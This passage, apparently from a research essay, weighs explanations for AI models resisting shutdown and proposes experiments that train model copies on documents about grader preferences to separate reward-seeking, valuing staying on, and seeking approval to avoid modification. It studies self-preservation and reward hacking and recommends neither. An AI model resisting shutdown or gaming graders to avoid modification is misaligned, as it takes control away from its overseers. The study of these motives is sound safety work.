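| It expects a grader to reward finishing | Evidence that graders reward stopping |
| It values staying on for its own sake | An equally good way to stay on without resisting |
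| It has a habit of continuing | Further training, but not new information |

A clearer prompt can't distinguish between the first three explanations, because telling a model that shutdown takes priority changes the goal it has been given, its evidence about the user and its prediction of how a grader will score it. A model that optimizes only for a high score would therefore also have complied in Google DeepMind's experiment.

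A better experiment would combine the methods above. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that graders reward finishing the task and users want prompt shutdown, and a second copy on documents saying that graders reward prompt shutdown and users want the task finished. Both copies would then receive signed requests to stop, and in half the trials another system would take over the task. If the first copy stopped less often than the second, that would be evidence of reward-seeking. If both stopped only when another system took over, that would suggest their goal was to get the task completed.

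Even this would not show why a model wanted the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues note that some models might value approval in itself, while others might seek it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. To tell these apart, researchers could add documents stating that developers discard this grader's scores and never use them to change the model. A model that values approval in itself should still follow the grader, but one that seeks approval to avoid modification should no longer have a reason to.
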